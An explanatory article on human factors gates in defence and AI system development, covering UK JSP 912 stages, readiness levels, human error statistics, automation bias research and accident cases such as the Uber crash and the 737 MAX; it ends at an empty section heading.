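# Human factors gates in the development of autonomous and AI systems: what must be shown about people before a system advances

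## What a human factors gate is

A human factors gate is a decision point in a system's development at which work continues only if those in charge accept specified evidence about the people who will operate the system, maintain it or live with its effects. The evidence might be a timed trial with future operators or an analysis of how many maintainers a unit can spare. Defence ministries use such gates when they buy equipment, and several civil regulators apply something similar before they approve a product.

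A gate is part of a system's lifecycle, the sequence of stages from first concept to design, test, use and disposal. Suppose a railway company wants to replace the ticket machines at its 300 stations. It works out what the machines have to do, pays a supplier to design one, tries ten of them at a busy station, orders the rest, runs them for fifteen years and scraps them. Before the board signs the large order, the engineers must show that the machine takes payment and prints a valid ticket. Somebody must also show that passengers, including first-time users and people in wheelchairs, can buy the right ticket within two minutes without calling for staff. If a quarter of them give up during the trial, the board does not sign, even if the machine works technically. The meeting is a gate because the board can refuse to sign based on the results; if it would have signed regardless, the meeting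 would only be a review.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024) uses six stages: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal. Two large investment decisions come early, one on an outline business case after the concept work and one on a full business case after the assessment work. *Human Factors Integration (HFI)*, a set of slides by Anthony and Boardman from the ministry's human factors team, calls these decisions Initial Gate and Main Gate.

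Anthony and Boardman describe a tipping point at which a project team best understands its users' needs but can no longer change the design. By then little money or goodwill is left, the supplier fears that comments from users will cause delay and expense, and usability faults have become something to bargain over. The slides contain no project data, so this account rests on the experience of two practitioners, but it explains why people in the field want a gate before the design starts as well as one at the end.

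### Human factors, and the process that manages it

Human factors is the study of what people can and cannot do, and the use of that knowledge in designing the systems they work with. *Introduction to human factors* (2024), from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes the aim as making jobs and equipment fit people. The field draws on psychology, physiology, biomechanics and anthropometry (the measurement of bodies), among other sciences. It is also called ergonomics, and neither term has a single agreed definition, according to an older UK standard, the *Defence Standard Human Factors for Designers of Systems*.

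Human factors engineering and human factors integration (HFI) are easily confused. Human factors engineering applies human factors knowledge to a particular product, such as the height of a handle, the wording of a warning, or the split of work between machine and operator. HFI is a management process through which a project team identifies, tracks and resolves risks related to people over the whole life of the project. A good ergonomist can do excellent engineering on a ship's control panel in a project without HFI, where nobody is responsible for noticing that the navy cannot recruit enough sailors to staff the ship.

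Anthony and Boardman reduce human factors integration (HFI) to a single test of whether specific people, with specific equipment and training, can do their tasks to a stated standard under agreed conditions. A gate can use this test only once the people, equipment, training, tasks, standard and conditions have all been specified. Their example of a bad requirement is "The system shall be easy to use", because no trial could show that a supplier had failed it. A better requirement names a task, a time and the conditions.

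The ministry sorts the matters that HFI has to cover into five domains. In the table, the questions about ticket machines are illustrations.

| Domain | What it covers | A question about the ticket machines |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | How many people the system needs, and their physical, sensory and mental characteristics | Can the technicians the railway already employs lift out the cash box? |
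| Training | The knowledge and skill that individuals and teams need to operate and maintain the system | How long before a new technician can clear a paper jam alone? |
| Human factors engineering | The fit between the design and human bodies and minds, including which tasks go to the machine | Can a passenger read the screen in low sun? |
| System safety and health hazards | Death, injury and illness, in normal use as well as after a fault | Does the service hatch trap fingers? |
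| Organisational and social | The structure, ways of working and social setting around the system | Who helps a stranded passenger at a station with no clerk? |

Older UK documents list seven domains because they separate manpower (the number of people) from personnel (their characteristics), and system safety from health hazards. The glossary of the 2024 guidance still lists seven.

The American counterpart of HFI is human systems integration (HSI). The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page lists seven domains. Four have the same names as on the older British list: manpower, personnel, training and human factors engineering. The other three are safety and occupational health, habitability (whether people can live and work in the system), and survivability, which includes protecting the force. The two lists cover much the same topics, except that the British one has no separate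 heading for survivability and the American one has none for organisational questions.

A decision in one domain affects the others. More automation may change the number of staff a system needs, and the remaining staff may need longer training because they now deal only with unusual cases. The Ministry of Defence expects training and organisational questions to matter more for a commercial off-the-shelf product than for one built to order, where engineers can still change the design. Anthony and Boardman report that attention on most projects drifts towards human factors engineering. Someone judging a gate can check for this fairly quickly, since extensive evidence on screens and controls with little on staffing is a bad sign.

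### Ready for people, and people who are ready

Engineers have long rated the maturity of a technology using technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1, where researchers have observed a basic principle, to 9, where the finished product is in operational use. The test settings become more demanding as the levels rise, from a laboratory at level 4 to a relevant environment at levels 5 and 6 and an operational one at level 7. The scale lets managers in different organisations compare progress in the same terms and plan the next tests, but it does not rate how well the technology suits its users.

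*History and Current Status of Human Readiness Levels*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation by Judi See (2019), illustrates the gap with the US Army's Stinger missile, which took 18 separate steps to fire. The missile's designers aimed for a certain kill probability and assumed that the soldier would perform perfectly. When real soldiers operated the weapon, the probability was 30% lower.

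Simple arithmetic shows how easily that can happen. If a soldier gets each step right 98 times in 100, slips are independent, and any slip spoils the shot, the chance of getting all 18 steps right is 0.98^18, or about 70%. This calculation is only an illustration, not a reconstruction of what went wrong with Stinger. See's evidence is also thin. She cites a 1986 newspaper report, and she rates the missile at TRL 9 in hindsight, since the nine-level scale came into use only in 1991. Her claim that a human readiness scale would have exposed the trouble before the army fielded the missile is plausible but untested.

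Human readiness, as See uses the term, describes how ready a technology is for the people who have to use it. The term can be misread as a rating of the people themselves. Operator readiness is the separate term for whether enough people with the right training, practice and procedures are in place.

A good design and people who are ready to work with it can each exist without the other. The railway's machines could pass every trial with passengers and still go into service before any technician has learned to repair them. An army could drill its soldiers until they complete all 18 steps without a mistake, but the design would still be poor, and the army would have to pay for extra training for every new recruit.

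The distinction matters at a gate because different people have to fix the problems. The developer can redesign a confusing control, but only the organisation that uses the system, which European AI law calls the deployer, can hire, train and write procedures. A gate based only on the developer's file will miss whatever the deployer has failed to do. The two kinds of readiness are tested together at the end of the lifecycle. For the last step on its system readiness scale, the Ministry of Defence expects a demonstration, under operational conditions, that the equipment works with the personnel, procedures, support and training.

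A system can do well on both counts and still come to harm through wrong use, and here the vocabulary is at its worst.

### Three meanings of "misuse"

In product safety, misuse is use outside the purpose the maker had in mind, such as resting hot coffee on a ticket machine. A sensible designer prevents this by sloping the top. The EU's AI Act follows this tradition. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider, roughly the developer, sets the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A company that advertises a tool for a task therefore makes that task part of the intended purpose, even if the manual excludes it.

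Researchers on automation use "misuse" in another sense, to mean over-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) apply it to an operator who trusts the automation too far, stops checking it properly, or lets it bias a decision. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) adopted the same sense in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. The stock example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew used its automated navigation system only for navigation but relied on it too much. Lee and See (2004) recount in *Trust in Automation* that the system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

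Parasuraman and Riley paired misuse with "disuse", the neglect of automation that would have helped, and traced much of it to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of healthy checks, then 100,000 checks will produce about 99 genuine alarms and 999 false ones. Roughly ten alarms in eleven are false, and operators learn to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. Abuse can push operators into over-reliance or neglect, so an investigator who stops at the operator's mistake would miss its role.

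In AI safety, "misuse" usually means that someone intends harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers people who deliberately use a model to harm public safety or national security, for instance by developing a weapon or mounting a cyberattack, and leaves accidental harm out of scope. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, likewise defines misuse by the user's intention to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It puts "mistakes", where the AI system causes harm without realising it, in a separate group and sets them aside, arguing that ordinary safety engineering can deal with them.

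These differences can cause honest misunderstandings at a gate. For example, a developer may write that it has tested a model for misuse, meaning that experts tried and failed to get its help with a weapon. A hospital manager may read the same sentence as an assurance that tired doctors will not accept a wrong answer. The remedies also differ. Vetting customers and monitoring their requests may stop a criminal, but would not have helped the crew of the *Royal Majesty*.

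From here on, "foreseeable misuse" means using a system, without hostile purpose, in a way that was not intended but that designers could have expected. This definition is slightly narrower than the EU wording, which does not mention motive. "Over-reliance" means trusting a system more than its performance warrants, and "malicious use" means deliberately using a system to cause harm.

### Where the gates came from

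The technology scale came first. According to See, NASA developed the initial idea in 1969, during the Apollo programme, formally defined the levels in 1989 and first used all nine in 1991. The US Department of Defense adopted the scale in 1999.

Work on the human side developed over the same period. Anthony and Boardman trace British guidance back to a 1971 publication for designers of naval equipment. In the mid-1980s the US Army started a programme called MANPRINT, short for manpower and personnel integration. The British Army adopted it, and the Ministry of Defence extended it to all three services and renamed it Human Factors Integration (HFI). By 2000, HFI was mandatory on all UK defence acquisition projects, according to Harmer, Evans and Wilkinson of the contractor BAE Systems. Practical guidance for project teams followed in 2001, a process handbook in 2005 and Joint Service Publication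 (JSP) 912 in 2010. The ministry's web page for the policy, *Human Factors Integration in defence systems (JSP 912)*, dates from 2014. The ministry issued version 3.0 in March 2024 and last updated the page that May.

In 2010, a speaker at an Aerospace Medical Association meeting proposed "human readiness levels", and a student at the US Naval Postgraduate School drew up the first version in a thesis. Defence projects had managed human factors for decades, but until then they had no rating that a programme manager could read alongside the technology readiness level (TRL).

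Anyone who runs a human factors gate, or judges whether a project properly passed one, needs to know what the project must show about people, how it can show it, and for whom the method works. The last question is the least settled. A defence ministry can usually name its users, their tasks and their training before it buys anything. The developer of a general-purpose AI model may not know who will use it, for what, or after how much practice, because the model can perform a wide range of tasks inside products that other companies build.

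## How much deployment failure comes from human error

The case for human factors gates usually starts from accident statistics. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), a draft American standard for rating how ready a technology is for its users, states that human error "can account for" 60% to 90% of accidents and incidents across many kinds of system. If that is right, a developer who tests only the hardware and software will miss the source of most accidents. But only one of the four studies the standard cites for this range is clearly a large count of accidents.

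### What the four studies counted

In *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006) reviewed official investigation reports on American commercial aviation from 1990 to 2002 and found an error by aircrew or supervisors in 1,020 of 1,516 accidents. They report this as 68%, but the totals give 67%. Averaging the thirteen yearly percentages gives 68%.

This count includes every accident in which error was at least one of the causes. Weather, darkness or other physical surroundings also played a part in 592 of the same 1,020 accidents. Counted the same way, the environment "accounts for" at least 39% of all 1,516 accidents, and the two shares overlap. Neither figure is the proportion of accidents that removing the cause would prevent.

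The coding also limits what the study can show. Six flight instructors, each with about 16 hours of training in the method, sorted the causes into categories, with at least two of them coding each accident. They agreed more than 85% of the time. However, they could sort only the causes that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, had already named. Among the 1,020 accidents, they found 50 with a fault in the organisation's procedures or oversight, 15 with a fault in the cockpit technology, and none in which a supervisor had left a known problem uncorrected. These low counts may mean that the airlines were well run and the cockpits well designed, or that the investigators did not look as far as management and design. Shappell and colleagues concede that even well-meaning investigators often miss organisational influences. Agreement between coders cannot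 settle the question, because they read the same reports.

The other three citations give the range much less support. In *Application of SHERPA to Identify and Prevent Human Errors in Control Units*, Ghasemi, Nasleseraji and colleagues (2013) studied a methanol plant in Iran. They broke the operators' tasks into steps and listed 222 possible errors. They did not count accidents, and they note that the plant had no accurate record of errors. Their introduction does include a figure within the 60–90% range, but they take it from a textbook. It is the claim by the safety pioneer Heinrich, who published his axioms of industrial safety in 1931, that unsafe acts caused 88% of some 75,000 accidents.

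Vaurio (2009), in *Human factors, human reliability and risk assessment in license renewal*, estimated how much human error contributes to the modelled accident risk of one nuclear power plant, and describes the results as "very plant-specific". Chen, Wall and colleagues (2013), in *A Human and Organisational Factors (HOFs) analysis method for marine casualties*, offer a method for sorting the causes of accidents at sea, not a survey of how often each cause occurs. An aviation count, a list of imagined errors, a risk model and a sorting method cannot be averaged into a general rate.

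Other industries report similar figures. *Application of a SOAM based systemic method to conduct a comprehensive analysis* (de Maya et al., 2022) repeats claims from earlier papers that human error at least partly causes 75% to 96% of marine casualties, and that human factors play a part in around 80%. The agreement between fields means less if each one attributes to human error any accident in which somebody made a mistake.

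A high human share can also be a sign of engineering success. Suppose machines and people each cause 50 accidents a year. If engineers eliminate 40 of the machine-caused accidents, the human share rises from 50% to 83%, even though people make as many errors as before and travel is much safer. This has happened to some extent in commercial aviation, where better engines, airframes and avionics were the easy improvements. The share also covers only accidents and incidents. A system that soldiers leave in its box, or that needs twice the planned staff, has failed in deployment but does not appear in any of these databases.

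### The 94% figure for road crashes

The best-known number of this kind comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its investigators went to the scene of 5,470 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007, a sample weighted to represent about 2.19 million crashes. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), they assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of crashes (plus or minus 2.2 points), to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the remaining 2%.

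The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable, and is often the last failure in the chain. Investigators normally assigned one per crash. If a driver brakes late on a badly lit bend with worn tyres, several factors could qualify, but investigators would tend to choose the late braking because it is the most immediate. NHTSA states that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as a finding of fault.

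Of the driver-related reasons, 41% were failures to notice something, including inattention and distraction, and 33% were poor decisions such as driving too fast for the conditions. Another 11% were failures of control, and 7% were in a category made up mostly of drivers falling asleep. This breakdown is more useful to a designer than the 94% attributed to drivers, because it suggests where a warning or a slower road might work. The 2% attributed to vehicles is weak evidence because investigators looked at cars only from the outside, so they mainly found faults in visible parts such as tyres.

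Readers drop the caveat easily. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) quotes NHTSA's warning against presenting the number as the share of crashes that drivers cause. In testimony attached to a copy of the brief in the Maine legislature's files, a citizen tells lawmakers that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%. The citizen urges them to pass a bill on vehicle inspections, arguing that there is no evidence that inspections help. The 2% figure cannot support that argument because nobody had inspected the vehicles properly.

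An older American study, from 1979, found 92.6%. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in legal cases, describes that figure as the share of accidents to which driver error *contributes*. The two figures are similar, but they measure different things, so one does not replicate the other.

### How errors arise

The percentage of failures blamed on human error is a poor guide to design. Knowing how errors happen is more useful, because a team can look for the conditions that produce errors before anyone has an accident.

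In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason separated slips from mistakes. In a slip, the person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, as when a technician means to switch off one ticket machine and switches off the one next to it. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when the technician misreads a fault code and replaces a working part. Shappell and colleagues use nearly the same division. They found skill-based ("doing") errors in 56.5% of their 1,020 accidents and decision ("thinking") errors in 36.7%. They count deliberate rule-breaking separately, as violations, and found it in 23.1%.

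Experienced people are especially prone to slips because they perform routine actions with little conscious attention, and a distraction can disrupt them. Changing the task can therefore prevent far more slips than telling people to be careful. Ghasemi and colleagues cite an estimate from gas compressor stations that an operator forgets a step one time in ten without a reminder and three times in a thousand with a checklist. Mistakes need other remedies, such as clearer information or better training.

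Reason also distinguished active failures, which front-line workers commit, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create earlier and which lie dormant until something triggers them. In his "Swiss cheese" picture, each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* is the textbook example. In March 1987 it left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people, as Human Reliability's *SCTA in Reverse (Part 1)* (2025) recounts. The active failure was that the seaman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The official inquiry under Mr Justice Sheen (1987) found the latent condition, which was that the bridge had no light to show the captain whether the doors were shut. Captains had asked the company for one, but managers had dismissed the request. *The Capsizing of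 the Herald of Free Enterprise*, from the ship insurer UK P&I Club, finds negligence among the crew and significant responsibility in the company's management, but the accident would still count as human error in a table of causes.

Automation adds its own causes of human error. A person who only monitors a machine sees long stretches in which nothing happens, and their attention declines. Norman Mackworth showed this in 1948 by having observers watch for occasional double jumps by a pointer stepping around a blank dial. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Monitoring also removes the small actions by which people keep track of a situation, so when the machine fails, they have to work out what is going on before they can act.

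Operators can miss more automation failures when the automation's reliability is constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had no other tasks detected failures well in both conditions, so the problem arises when people must do other work while monitoring automation of constant reliability. A test in which operators only monitor the automation can therefore miss it.

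Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task and gave half of them an aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges responded to 97% of those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges were correct and the students knew they were reliable. The comparison with unaided students makes the experiment strong, but its results may not hold for airline pilots.

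Later work with medical AI finds the same pattern among professionals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

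Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group could consult sound advice from a chatbot on six cases, and the other group's advice contained planted errors in three of them. The second group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the first 85%. The study is a preprint, and neither it nor the mammogram study had readers working without advice, so part of each gap may reflect the help that good advice gives. Still, a training course had not made the doctors safe from bad advice. (How a test team measures over-reliance in a particular system is a matter for user testing.)

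Skills decline more slowly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when a machine takes over the routine work, the operator must handle the hardest cases with skills that no longer get any practice. Evidence from AI tools is recent. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI polyp detector. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain some of the drop.

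Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers working with the AI company Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the unassisted group averaged 67%. This result concerns skills that people never acquired rather than skills they lost, but an organisation that relies on staff to catch a system's errors needs to worry about both.

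### Four cases, and where the fault could have shown

The Stinger missile is the simplest case: it took 18 steps to fire, and its designers assumed a perfect soldier. *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020) gives the shortfall in kill probability as "lower by 30%", which could mean a fall from 90% to 60% or from 90% to 63%. With evidence this thin, the kind of fault matters more than the exact size of the shortfall. The designers could have counted the steps on paper in the concept stage and timed a few soldiers performing them with a wooden mock-up in the assessment stage, long before the army paid for missiles.

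During the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry report on the Tornado, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad and took little account of the weapons Iraq actually had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery was working without its full communications. The battery's operators had very little time and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

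The US Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) describes a largely automatic operating protocol designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, there were some 41,000 coalition flights and very few enemy missiles. Here again, when real threats are rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false, and a false alarm could lead to a missile being fired at a friendly aircraft. A simulation with realistic traffic, including friendly aircraft, could have exposed the problem in the assessment or demonstration stage. Exercises had repeatedly exposed the poor performance of the identification equipment, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Better testing would not have helped with that fault, because it was already known; someone needed the authority to refuse to let the system advance.

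In the third case, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had programmed that system to wait one second before reacting to a hazard, to prevent needless braking. Avoiding the collision therefore depended on the safety driver, who was watching a video on her phone.

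The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It added that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about complacency. The company had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and managers rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras inside the cars. Mackworth's dial experiments had provided reason to doubt the reliability of a lone monitor seventy years before. Evidence that the crew could monitor the road reliably should have been asked for before the first drive on a public road, and again when the crew was cut to one, since that change removed a safeguard without changing the software.

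Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A new flight-control function, MCAS, could repeatedly push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise and counter the movement promptly. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface without reproducing the sensor fault that would trigger it. As a result, the test pilots did not face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that the two crews faced.

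Boeing also had an early warning. According to a US House committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, compared with the roughly four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and judged the result catastrophic. The test took place about three years before the aircraft first flew, early enough to change the design or at least to repeat the trial with ordinary airline pilots and the full set of alarms.

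These cases are famous because they ended badly, and an analyst who knows the outcome will find a missed chance to prevent it in almost any project file, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a gate would prevent an accident. But in each case, the people in charge had made an assumption about human performance that was specific enough to test, and had either not tested it or not acted on the result, which a gate can check.

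### The objection to "human error"

Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot and safety researcher, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that a finding of human error should start an investigation and never end it. The last person to act is the easiest to identify, and naming that person spares everyone involved earlier. Erik Hollnagel goes further in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), arguing that workers constantly adjust to shortages of time and information, and that the same adjustments usually succeed but occasionally lead to an accident. On this view, observers label an action an error once they know the outcome, so an error count is a count of judgements made in hindsight.

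Experimental evidence supports the claim about hindsight. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the ending they had heard as more likely than the others did, and they could not set the knowledge aside when he asked them to. An investigator reading a cockpit transcript after a crash also knows the outcome and has the same difficulty ignoring it.

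Even old, simple cases can be reclassified. Shappell and colleagues describe aircraft in which the flap lever closely resembled the landing gear lever, so pilots frequently raised the wheels while still on the ground. One coder could record these events as pilot slips and another as design faults. Both would be accurate, since the pilots did move the wrong lever and changing the lever's design eliminates the error.

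If Dekker and Hollnagel are right, the 60–90% range is not a meaningful measure of causes, but their argument supports having gates. If most of what looks like error starts in the design, staffing and procedures, it should be dealt with while those can still be changed. The gate should then examine the conditions under which ordinary people will have to work. This view weakens the argument that human error is a defect of people, to be remedied with more training or more automation. Uber's safety driver, for example, was there because the automation was unfinished.

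The objection also has limits. Some people do drive drunk or ignore a rule they understand, and it would be odd to describe the violations in all 236 of the aviation accidents that involved them as reasonable adjustments. Always holding the system responsible can also leave nobody in particular to fix it. This second problem is the more practical one for a gate, and the answer is to give each assumption about people a named owner with the power to change the design.

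### What AI incident records can add

A count for AI systems like the one for aviation would be useful, but the available data are much poorer. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies largely on news reports, whose writers rarely have access to the software, the training records or the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. For this reason, Pittaras and McGregor (2022), who designed a scheme for coding technical causes in that database, have their coders mark a cause as "known" or "potential".

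The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses a language model to sort the same reports by, among other things, whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. This is fast and consistent, but the choice between human and AI has the same weakness as NHTSA's critical reason. If a lawyer files a brief containing court cases invented by a chatbot, the cause could be classed as human or AI, and both labels would leave out the firm that provided the tool but no time to check its output. Even perfect agreement between coders would show only that they apply the rule in the same way. In aviation, coders worked from professional investigations, and organisational causes still hardly appeared. A percentage of AI incidents due to "human error" would therefore deserve less trust than Shappell's 68%. It also could not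 serve as a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uses went unreported.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the draft standard. People's actions are part of most aviation and road accidents that investigators examine, but no sound general figure exists for the share that human error *causes*, or for the share that a gate would prevent. Experiments support a claim more useful to a project team, that people fail in predictable ways when a system requires them to watch reliable automation for hours, overrule advice that is usually right, or perform a long sequence without a slip. Someone running a gate should ask the developer to list every place where the design depends on a person noticing, deciding or acting in time, and to show the test result for each, rather than accept the 94% figure in their place.

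## What defence rules require at each stage

Under JSP 912, the UK Ministry of Defence expects each project to maintain a register of people-related risks, assumptions, issues, dependencies and opportunities, in which every entry has an owner, a priority and a plan for dealing with it. The register is part of a process that starts before design begins and continues while the equipment is in use.

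The process has six stages: user need definition, system requirements definition, tender assessment, detailed system design, test and acceptance, and in-service feedback. They roughly follow the ministry's lifecycle from concept to disposal, known as CADMID after the initials of its six phases. Disposal has no separate HFI stage because the ministry generally expects designers to deal with it in advance.

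### From user need to in-service feedback

In the concept phase, the military command that wants the equipment appoints someone as its "HFI Focus", usually alongside other duties. This person writes a plan and studies accident records and feedback on the equipment already in service. They also note the features of that equipment that work well, since keeping them may reduce training later. They work out who will operate, maintain and support the new system, and check with personnel departments that the forces can supply these people in time.

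The results go into two documents that support the outline business case. The user requirements document sets out what the forces need to be able to do, and the concept of employment describes how they expect to use the system. Later requirements have to trace back to the user requirements, so if nobody mentions people at this stage, a human factors requirement in the contract becomes hard to justify.

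The second stage runs from late in the concept phase through the assessment phase. The project team that will buy the system appoints its own HFI Focus and carries out an Early Human Factors Analysis, a study of people-related risks that every project must do in some depth. The team then writes the system requirements. For each requirement that concerns people, the interested parties agree on an owner, a priority, a way of proving compliance, a threshold level of performance that the system must reach, and an objective level that the ministry would like it to reach.

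For the railway's ticket machines, the threshold might be that 90% of first-time users buy the right ticket within two minutes, and the objective might be 97%. A weak threshold weakens every later gate because it is the pass mark for tests that may happen years afterwards. The ministry publishes generic requirements in Defence Standard 00-251, but a team must adapt them to its own system before anyone can measure them.

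When companies bid for the contract, they must submit at least an HFI plan and a statement of compliance with each human factors requirement. The project team assesses these and may ask an independent specialist whether the design could achieve what the bidder claims. This check matters most for off-the-shelf products because the ministry can barely influence their design, though the team may be able to test the actual product before choosing it. Approving the full business case at the end of this phase means approving a particular solution.

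In the demonstration phase, the supplier takes over most of the work. It analyses tasks and workload, builds prototypes and tries them with representative users. A joint working group of users, engineers, trainers and safety specialists reviews the results. The ministry's HFI Focus approves the supplier's plan, but approving the plan does not mean accepting the system. The ministry also has to manage limits that the design cannot remove. For example, if it accepts a system that fits only a certain range of body sizes, its personnel staff have to select operators within that range.

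The supplier normally runs the acceptance tests. The HFI Focus checks the test specifications beforehand, watches the tests and confirms that the reports describe them fairly. If the system misses a requirement, the supplier has to quantify and justify the shortfall, and nobody may close an entry in the register without the working group's agreement. By this stage the supplier is freezing the design step by step, so a shortfall is more likely to lead to extra training or a relaxed requirement than to a redesign.

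The ministry expects problems that testing missed to appear once a system is in service. For maintenance, it tells teams to compare work as managers imagine it, as the manual prescribes it and as technicians do it. If technicians routinely skip a step, the team should find out why before the shortcut becomes normal. After a significant upgrade, the project goes back through the earlier stages, on a scale that suits the change.

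### What must exist before each advance

The ministry rates a project's progress with nine system readiness levels (SRLs), which cover the whole system across nine disciplines, including HFI. When officials review a project at key decision points, they use evidence of the level it has reached.

| Level | HFI goal | What must exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team understands the human issues in the user requirements | An analysis of those issues and their risks, reflected in the requirements, plans and costs for the outline business case |
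| 2 | Human roles in the system are clear | More detailed work on staffing, job design, workload, performance shortfalls and safety management |
| 3 | The requirements for supporting people are clear | Human factors system requirements based on a full understanding of the capability |
| 4 | Those requirements are in the system requirements document | Agreement with the other disciplines on who is responsible for what |
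| 5 | A first HFI evaluation is complete | Specifications with clear human performance targets, and predictions of how easily people could operate, maintain and support each bidder's solution |
| 6 | Sub-systems work in a representative environment | Tests of the main sub-systems in a simulated operational setting |
| 7 | A prototype works in an integration environment | A demonstration of the prototype, with all major sub-systems running, in a high-fidelity simulation |
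| 8 | The ministry has accepted the human-related aspects of the design | A demonstration of the final pre-production system in a representative vehicle, ship or other platform |
| 9 | The project can manage remaining HFI issues in service | A demonstration under operational conditions with the actual personnel, procedures, support and training |

The table comes from what the ministry calls a "simple self-assessment tool", so a project team may be rating its own work. None of the goals contains a number. One team could claim level 7 after a smooth demonstration by three expert operators, and another only after testing thirty ordinary ones. "High-fidelity" is also open to interpretation. Boeing's simulator tests, for example, did not include the full set of alarms. Anyone judging a claimed level should ask for the thresholds in the system requirements and the matching test reports.

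Under JSP 912, the HFI Focus advises the project team leader, who is responsible for getting the system accepted into service. JSP 912 does not give the HFI Focus a veto over the system. The HFI Focus may also have little expertise. One passage of the guidance sets basic "awareness" of HFI as the minimum, while another asks for technical membership of the professional body for ergonomics, or support from someone who has it. The supplier's specialists should qualify for the higher grade of registered member.

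In the Patriot case, people knew the identification equipment was faulty, and nobody stopped the system from advancing. JSP 912 makes it harder for such a fault to disappear from the records, but the project leader or the officials who approve the business case must still be willing to refuse to let the project advance. Staged contracts can help them, because the ministry can stop before it has committed to the whole purchase. The ministry recommends these for uncertain projects, either as a series of separate contracts or as one long contract with break points.

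### What the ministry adds for AI

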